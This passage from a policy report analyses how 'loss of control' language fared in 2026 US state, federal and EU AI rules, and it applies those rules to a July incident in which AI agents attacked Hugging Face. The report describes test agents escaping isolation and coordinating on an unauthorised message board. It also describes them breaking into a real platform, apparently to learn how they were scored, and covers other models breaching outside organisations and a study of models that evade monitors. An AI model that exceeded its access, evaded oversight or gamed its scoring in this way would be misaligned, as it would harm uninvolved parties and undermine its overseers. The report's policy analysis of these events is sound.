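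Like the states, the federal drafters did not define loss of control. Their bill is stricter in other ways. A developer that broke its reporting and transparency rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and help enforce the rules. The commerce secretary could also order a company to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed this version, the loss-of-control wording would remain in a stronger law, but the states could no longer add to it.

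The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Large developers would have up to a year after it became law to publish their federal safety frameworks. If the bar on state duties took effect at once, there might be no enforceable framework in the meantime. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

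### Floor preemption and the midterms

On 19 November, just over two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption". The federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. If the federal deadline for incident reports were five days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California could no longer allow 15 days.

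Other comparisons would be harder because New York's law could be stricter than the federal law on timing but weaker on which events count. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear whether a court would compare whole laws or individual duties, and who would make the first judgement.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. It also reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will control both chambers from January 2027.

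This makes a federal ceiling on state frontier laws much less likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects the push for preemption in Congress to stall, because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum. But Congress won't necessarily pass a federal minimum either. Even if every Democratic senator voted for one, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the Democrats will be well short of that. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as an opening for lighter regulation that both sides could accept.

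If neither side gets its bill, the state laws stay in force. States may still have to defend them in court, because Trump's Executive Order 14365 and the litigation task force do not depend on Congress. More states may also pass frontier laws. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

### One national standard or state law

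In November 2025, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said companies needed a "harmonized national approach", though preemption was not "really an objective" in itself. He argued that states might define the same product differently and that small businesses might withdraw from a state where compliance was too difficult.

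CCIA estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about three laws that apply to a small number of very large developers.

The complaint about a patchwork is also weaker for frontier laws than for most AI rules, because the three states share their main definitions and cover only companies that train frontier models. But supporters of the FRONTIER Act could reply that the danger is national, because the harm from a runaway model would not be confined to one state, and a developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepted part of this argument at the December debate. He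 thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states should handle issues such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

Supporters of state law note that Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try out rules for Congress to copy. He said of the proposed freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn the existing floor of state law "into a federal ceiling". Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

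On loss of control, Carson's objection is stronger as a warning about the future than as a description of immediate losses. The July bill covers more incidents than the state laws do, so replacing those laws could improve reporting. But the bill would let federal officials raise the computing threshold, not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them, and states might no longer be free to act first.

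## The 2026 agent incidents and the federal return to the subject

On 11 July 2026, twelve days before the FRONTIER Act reached the House, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began breaking into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face without permission. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar cases. By the end of September, President Trump had signed a safety agreement with the heads of six technology companies.

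The federal texts of 2026 mostly treat the danger as hacking or crime. The exceptions are two voluntary documents, the White House Accord of 29 September and the October guidance on control incidents, which describe AI systems doing things their developers did not intend.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

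The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

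OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published reports on 26 August. All three are private organisations, and one of them had caused the incident.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By the end of September Anthropic had reported four such cases, and Meta had reported that a model reached beyond its environment during a test, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites.

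In these cases, companies were testing what their agents could do, the barriers around the tests failed, and the agents reached systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. The cases differ in how much the model is to blame. An agent in a badly configured test might attack a real company because it cannot tell that the company is not part of the exercise. The Hugging Face case is harder to explain that way, because so many agents got around the limits on communicating with each other.

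### The order and memorandum of June 2026

Trump had returned to AI safety before the July attack. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic described Mythos as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser "when directed by a user to do so". This describes a tool that is dangerous if the wrong person uses it.

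Trump wrote in the order that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and promised to deploy secure technology against "any and all threats to our country", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The instructions that follow concern cyber defence and crime, although neither phrase excludes a threat from the technology itself. The instructions due first, by 2 July, include better protecting national security systems and Defense Department networks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

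Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", is the part that deals with developers. It gave the Treasury, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others 60 days to act (Federal Register (2026)). The arrangement works in three steps:

- The agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
- The NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
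- The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the last step. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute, after technology executives objected. CSIS also reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had floated licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but no licensing system followed.

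The problem in July was that agents did things nobody had asked them to do, whereas a test of cyber capability measures what a model can do when asked. The test results would still help decide which models need the strongest containment, but the government gets access shortly before a release, and a developer may run its own hacking tests long before that.

Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", and it mentions people who use AI agents to do so, which treats the agent as a criminal's tool (White House). The main federal hacking law generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, so a prosecutor would struggle to use it against a company whose agents broke into a computer without the company's knowledge.

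The order binds federal agencies, but developers can decline to take part. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because five large developers already had testing agreements with CAISI.

Four days later Trump issued a national security memorandum on the government's use of AI. According to Klare, it requires testing AI systems used in military and intelligence work for "reliability" and "integrity", among other qualities. An agent that ignored its operators would fail a test of reliability, but so would one that often crashed. The memorandum also bans unlawful surveillance of Americans and lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy.

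That last provision is about controlling companies. Earlier in the year Anthropic had tried to stop the Pentagon from using its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the firm a "supply chain risk". Officials wanted to prevent suppliers from limiting how the military used their software. The passages Klare quotes use only words like "reliability" to cover the separate question of whether the military could always direct the software.

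Klare reads the June directives as a turn towards caution. He attributes it partly to "rogue behavior" by AI models, meaning cases where they got around limits programmers had set. CSIS thinks the change was slight and attributes it to Mythos. The wording of the order supports CSIS. "Rogue behavior" is Klare's own description, and the July attack cannot have been a reason for directives signed in June. Some of Anthropic's breaches had probably happened by then, but the company had not yet disclosed them.

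### The incident channel with China

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, the Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

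The broad word "incident" may be an advantage, because it can cover loss of control even though that phrase does not appear in the announcement. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and disrupted a Chinese hospital. Officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from the United States and might well suspect the American government. With a working channel, the Americans could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and share what they knew about stopping it. The channel could equally be used for an ordinary cyberattack by a criminal gang with an AI model.

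The channel is a political arrangement and puts no duty on developers. It also depends on governments knowing what has happened. In July, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were responsible, and a foreign government under attack might not wait that long to respond.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as making self-regulation the official response to the summer's failures. It runs to about a page, not counting signatures, and commits the companies to four layers of checks:

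- internal controls on the models
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others and sees that problems get fixed.

Under the first layer, companies are to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

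Monitoring alignment means looking at what a model tends to do, whereas the June order covered only what a model could do. The second phrase comes close to describing the Hugging Face attack. Business Standard and Mascellino both connect the phrase with the companies' disclosures, and another source seems unlikely.

The Accord therefore includes wording on loss of control, but it names only one symptom, access to computer systems. If a model resisted shutdown but never touched an outside system, only the word "alignment" would cover it, and only if the company thought to test for it. The word "controls" appears repeatedly, but it refers to a company's internal checks. The Accord contains no explicit promise to keep the ability to correct or stop a model.

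The Accord's word "unintended" is also broader than the wording in the October guidance. If a hacker tricks a company's agent into entering a bank's systems, the company did not intend it, so the Accord applies. Under the October guidance, the hacker is the cause, so the event is not a control incident.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The Accord creates no legal duty or government auditor and prescribes no testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

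The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and that every company training and deploying frontier models should take the same steps. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

A public voluntary promise can also have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it broke its promise. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act if a listed company had misled its investors. For example, a company that falsely told shareholders it had hired an outside auditor to check its models would be in trouble under laws that aren't specific to AI, but one that hired a lenient auditor would probably be safe.

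iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in December that the companies had met government officials and promised to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House expected the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will look at alignment as well as cyber skills, or how much of their findings the companies will publish.

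### The definition of "super intelligence"

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on the same day as the Accord. He told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of the new term. No proposal appears to have been published by early December. According to Arnold & Porter, the order does not say whether the text must be public, so Kratsios may have sent one to the president privately.

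For now, the term keeps the statutory meaning of artificial intelligence, which does not mention control. The statute describes a system as working towards "human-defined objectives", but the worry about loss of control is largely that a system will pursue objectives nobody gave it.

Biden's order included the risk of losing control of AI by defining a class of models partly through their ability to evade human control. Kratsios could do something similar with the new definition. He has to say whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory one, which other laws need to change to match, and what further action the president should take (Business Today). Only Congress could then write the new definition into a statute.

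Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* expects Kratsios to build on his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He spoke there of economic growth and scientific discovery, warned against new international bodies that could hold back innovation, and mentioned model testing, cybersecurity and the prosecution of harmful uses. If the definition is based on that speech, it is unlikely to mention control. Mondaq adds that the package could include preemption of state AI laws, which would reopen the dispute in Congress by another route.

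Trump's public remarks have been about the term "super intelligence". In late November he announced that the SEC would soon mandate its use, though a binding rule might violate the First Amendment (The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026)).

He also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's job includes drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*). The word "enabled" suggests misuse, in which someone uses AI to carry out a threat, though an official could probably also plan for runaway agents under this heading.

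| Federal text, 2026 | Closest wording | What it mainly describes | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, 2 June | "advanced cyber capabilities" | Hacking skill and criminal use | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers |
| Memorandum, 6 June | "reliability" | Faulty or insecure systems in government use | Binds agencies, and suppliers through contracts |
| US-China channel, 25 September | AI incidents | Left open | Political arrangement |
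| White House Accord, 29 September | "alignment"; access "in unintended ways" | Conduct that developers did not intend | Voluntary |
| Order 14434, 29 September | "human-defined objectives" | AI technology in general | Binds agencies |
| CAISSI guidance, 16 October | "significant uninstructed actions" | Loss of control, including mild cases | Voluntary |

### How the legal definitions apply to the July case

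When the agents attacked Hugging Face, California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were in force, but New York's and Illinois's laws were not. The published accounts describe a computer break-in and report no deaths or injuries, which mostly settles how SB 53 applies to the attack.

SB 53 lists loss of control and theft of model weights as reportable incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, so the July case does not qualify under either heading. A catastrophic risk did not materialise either, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion.

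The remaining ground for a report is deception. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply, because this was a test of hacking. The increased risk seems fairly easy to show, since hundreds of agents attacked a real company without supervision. It is harder to show that they deceived anyone. Posting on an unauthorised message board breaks a rule but does not necessarily create a false impression. The case would qualify if the agents disguised their messages so that OpenAI's staff would overlook them, or gave false accounts of what they were doing. OpenAI would then have had 15 days from discovery to report it, or until about 4 August.

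California's attorney general could also seek a fine under SB 53 if OpenAI did not maintain a level of containment it had promised in its published framework, whether or not the attack itself was reportable.

The EU's Code of Practice fits the facts better, because it counts losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model as a loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI apparently could still shut down its agents once it knew what they had done. But it had failed to direct about 700 of them for up to three days and did not find out until a week later. A company that learns about its agents' targets only afterwards can hardly be said to direct them reliably.

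One could object that the loss of control was too brief to count, but the Code does not require it to last. One could also object that the harm was too small to be a systemic risk under the AI Act. This objection is stronger for the July attack alone than for the risk as a whole, because the Code also covers what could happen next, and a model that can organise hundreds of copies against one platform might do the same to a power company.

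For reporting purposes, the Code treats the case as a serious cybersecurity breach, which requires a first report within five days. If OpenAI became aware of the breach on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July, more than a week before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The company might also argue that the Act exempts testing, but the Commission accepts that argument only until a model gets out.

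| Definition | Does the July case meet it? |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No, because regaining control was neither impossible nor, so far as is known, extremely costly |
| SB 53, loss-of-control incident | No, because nobody died or was injured |
| SB 53, deception incident | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI |
| Code of Practice, loss of control | Probably, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
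| Code of Practice, serious incident | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach |
| CAISSI guidance, October 2026 | Yes, if nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Probably, because the bill lists loss of control and requires no injury |

The federal guidance and the FRONTIER Act are the two texts that most clearly cover the case as a loss of control. Neither existed when it happened, and neither requires any company to report it.

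### Filings and official inquiries

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, because incident reports there are confidential. Anonymised summaries begin in 2027, but they may not let a reader identify the case. In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but by November the Commission had not announced a breach of the rules.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incident cannot have prompted it. Neither inquiry is a finding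 of wrongdoing, and the fullest public account of the facts still comes from OpenAI and the two private groups that reported alongside it.

Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share offering warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Lawyers list even unlikely dangers in such documents to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the danger is. It does show that the company's lawyers considered the risk worth disclosing.

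### What the incidents are evidence of

The European Commission has called the summer's cases "incidents of loss of control". Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control, according to iDNES.cz, and says its development cannot be slowed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published five months before the July attack, described wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is.

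The most systematic review of the experiments, by Uuk and colleagues, is cautious. It divides loss of control into eight properties that a dangerous system might have. Three of the authors rated each study on whether it measured the property, covered its full scope and would hold outside the laboratory. Six properties were rated "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (chasing a high score by means the designers did not want). Autonomous replication was only "speculative", because the two available studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) was "weakly implausible".

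The researchers think studies of the most dangerous properties may have to use artificial settings, because nobody could responsibly run a realistic test of whether a model will escape and attack people.

The July attack was an unplanned test of that sort. The systems were real, the victim had not agreed to take part, and the agents broke the rules without a researcher's contrived story to push them. The attack makes the objection about artificial settings much weaker than it was when Uuk and colleagues collected their studies. METR's account bears most directly on reward hacking, since the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how they would be scored. It is less relevant to self-replication, because breaking into a company's servers is different from setting up a copy of oneself there.

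An accident has other weaknesses as evidence. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. Here, the agents had a hacking task, a score to chase, a way to communicate and a barrier that did not hold, all at once. Investigators can infer motives from the agents' messages, as METR did, but they cannot be sure which of these conditions led to the attack. The figure of 700 also does not represent 700 independent cases. The agents were exchanging messages, so one agent's idea could have spread to the rest, and the attack may be statistically closer to a single event.

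In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the warning signs in current models as precursors to loss of control and try to measure how far they have developed. They use 29 tests to score each model on misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three scores, so a low score on one factor pulls down the total. If each factor ran from 0 to 1, a model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would score 0.064, about half the 0.125 of a model with 0.5 on all three.

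They then tested 13 models on 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model reached a harmful goal without being detected by the monitor. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but across individual scenarios it was 0.57. Capability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar abilities.

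One motive they measure is curiosity, which they define as exploring beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. That fairly describes agents that break into a company to find out how a test works. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers built each scenario by combining the same traits that their score measures, which made some agreement between score and behaviour likely from the start. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an old model that newer ones might easily fool. The study shows that its tests predict behaviour in its simulations, but nobody has yet shown that they would have predicted what happened in July.

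A sceptic could accept every fact about the July attack and still deny that it was an early case of loss of control. On this view, the agents hacked outside systems because OpenAI asked them to hack and failed to contain them. The fault was poor engineering or poor management, and better barriers would solve the problem. As evidence of poor management, the sceptic could point to a New York Times report, cited by Basu, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. The same reading fits Anthropic's misconfigured tests well.

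Poor containment explains the Hugging Face incident less well. It accounts for how the agents got out, but not why more than half of them joined an attack on a company that was not their target. Containing capable agents is also part of controlling them. If a leading developer cannot reliably contain a system whose skills it is deliberately testing, it has a control problem, whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

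Some warnings go further than the evidence supports. OpenAI contained the agents after it identified them, and METR does not attribute their actions to a wish to gain power or survive. Uuk and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that seek power and resist correction, because those would be the hardest to recover from. On Apollo Research's scale, the July case is probably a "deviation", the mildest degree. It may be an early case of something worse, but only in the sense that it shows such incidents can happen. Nobody yet knows how severe one could become.

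It is not known how often such incidents happen. The companies disclosed the cases they found, and OpenAI may have first learned of an attack on Hugging Face from the victim's announcement. Four incidents at Anthropic would be a much higher rate in a hundred comparable tests than in a million. The Commission has asked both companies for the number of incidents, but to calculate a rate it would also need the number of tests that ran without one.

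## Why the wording survived where it did

Of the laws that now mention loss of control, only the EU AI Act predates Trump's return to office. The three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice came afterwards. An explanation therefore has to cover both why the wording stayed in the AI Act and why legislators added it to new laws while the White House and the summit drafters were dropping it.

Five explanations seem plausible, though none fits every case: the legal form of the texts, what opponents of regulation chose to target, the low cost to companies, how the drafters worked, and party politics.

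### The legal form of the text

Biden's executive order best supports the explanation that the wording survived where it was harder to change. Trump revoked the order on his first day back, as one item in a long list, without needing anyone's consent. Changing the AI Act took the EU about eight months from the Commission's proposal, and Congress, the president and the FTC have not managed to displace any of the three state frontier laws.

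Colorado fits this explanation worst. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that the state's legislators weakened their statute on discrimination when they replaced it, under pressure from Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat. A statute protects a rule from a hostile president, but the legislature that passed it can still change it. New York's legislature did so within months, when it rewrote the RAISE Act to satisfy Governor Hochul.

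The frontier laws have hardly faced that test yet. They are so new that their legislatures have had little reason to reopen them.

Legal form also cannot explain why parts of the same law had different outcomes. In the Digital Omnibus, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but left its duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

### What the opponents aimed at

The AI Act's high-risk rules affect businesses throughout the economy because they cover everyday uses such as hiring, while its systemic-risk rules affect very few companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to comply.

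Governments made similar choices elsewhere. British ministers removed bias from their institute's remit but kept loss of control. Trump named only one state law, Colorado's, in his December 2025 order. According to the Associated Press, state lawmakers have also retreated from broad rules that would hold developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed several attempts.

Utah's HB 286 is the clearest exception. It had no discrimination rules like Colorado's, but the White House opposed it in a memo that the Associated Press describes as one sentence long, and the bill died.

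The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that the draft of Trump's order also targeted SB 53, calling it a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". Trump's staff may have left SB 53 out of the signed order because a law on discrimination was easier to attack, but they have not explained the change.

Some earlier opponents had the opposite priorities. In 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. According to The New Republic, they complained that it was "skewed toward" extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks and ignored discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. So this explanation applies mainly to the Trump administration and the EU's simplification drive from 2025 onwards, and only in part even to those.

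### The cost to companies

California offers something close to an experiment. The same senator put two bills on frontier models before the same governor a year apart. Newsom vetoed the expensive one and signed the cheap one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes both:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to do it | Not mentioned |
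| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer follows its own framework |
| Outside audit | Required | None |
| Oversight | A new state board | Existing offices |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Even for the cheapest of these, the maximum penalty would have been about $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a later one.

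In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same focus, so its scope cannot be what changed his mind, but its lighter burden could be. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as one that would build public trust while "continuing to spur innovation".

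Two other things had changed by then, which weakens the comparison. Newsom had asked for a policy based on evidence, and his working group had since produced a report he could point to. In his veto message, he had also cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national guidance. By September 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's order and the institute had a new name and new instructions, which made it harder to argue that the federal government was dealing with the problem.

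Companies already did much of what SB 53 requires. In its letter of support, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as developers with safety policies similar to its own. Stix and colleagues note that some developers had promised to test for abilities that could "undermine human control", so company policies covered loss of control before state law did. Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" and notes that the bill creates no new liability for harm.

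The Paris statement fits this explanation worst. Summit statements impose no duties, so naming loss of control would have cost companies nothing, but the drafters still left it out. Biden's reporting rule did not survive either, though complying would have been cheap for the few companies it covered. Low costs may make a law easier to pass, but they don't guarantee that governments will keep the wording.

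### Which companies supported the laws

Companies softened their positions as the bills became less strict. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than 50 supporters of SB 53, including trade unions, children's charities and AI safety groups. Anthropic is the only frontier developer among them. It backed the bill after Wiener had narrowed it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the result balanced safety and progress. No frontier developer registered against the bill under its own name. Two business groups, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, opposed it unless Wiener made further changes.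 Companies can oppose a bill through their trade associations, so silence from Google or Meta is weak evidence that they accepted this one.

OpenAI's position changed the most. The New Republic reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opposed California's efforts to regulate AI, and that the company subpoenaed a lawyer at Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, for all his documents about the bill. OpenAI also asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with California's requirements. By May 2026 OpenAI was testifying in favour of the Illinois bill.

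| | SB 53 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported | Signed |
| OpenAI | Registered no position | Supported | Signed |
| Google | Registered no position | Gave no comment | Signed |
| Meta | Registered no position | Gave no comment | Refused |
| xAI | Registered no position | Gave no comment | Signed the safety chapter only |

The entries on Illinois come from Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026), which also reports that a trade organisation representing other AI companies opposed SB 315.

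OpenAI had a practical reason to support the Illinois bill. It told legislators it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). A developer that already complies with California's law gives up little by accepting the same text in Illinois, and doing so reduces its risk of facing a different, stricter law.

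The Illinois bill added one real expense, a yearly audit, and the legislature passed it anyway. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told Shaw Local that audits would force start-ups to spend scarce capital on lawyers. But only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit, so few of the companies he described would have to pay for one. TechNet had a better argument. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, its representative said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard to judge by. Legislators responded by specifying who could conduct the audit and what it should include, and by delaying the requirement until 2028.

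### The money spent on Alex Bores

In New York, the clearest evidence of industry opposition is campaign spending. State assemblyman Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light regulation, made him its first target.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future had raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival committee, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. So Brockman was helping to fund a campaign against the author of one frontier law at about the time OpenAI was testifying in favour of another.

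By mid-June, more than $7 million had been spent against Bores, and groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). AI committees spent over $27 million on the race in total, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, and Bores lost by 35% to 39%.

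The result is poor evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act. Transformer notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had the support of the district's retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. The attack ads against Bores were about his former job at the data company Palantir and his funders. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the AI companies interested in the race.

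Most of this money also arrived too late to affect the law, because Hochul had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Bores reasonably warned that the spending would deter other legislators, but Illinois passed SB 315 in the last weeks of his campaign with almost no votes against it. The figures cover only federal campaigns, so they leave out any money companies spent lobbying state legislators.

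The industry's influence on the RAISE Act's text is easier to see in the penalties. The version that passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Legislators later cut the fines to align the law with California's, according to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026). The same set of amendments added the wording on loss of control.

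### Copied phrases and appointed experts

That makes New York the best case for the fourth explanation. Its legislators may have cared about loss of control, but wanting a uniform standard would have been enough reason to adopt California's definitions.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". Wiener told KQED that he wrote the bill to match the working group's findings. His press release quotes the group's statement that evidence for "loss of control concerns has grown" even in the three months between its draft and final reports.

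Illinois then took its text from the other two states. Shaw Local calls SB 315 "functionally the same" as their laws, and reports that lawmakers wanted a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Companies therefore helped spread the wording, whatever they thought of it, because they preferred one text to several.

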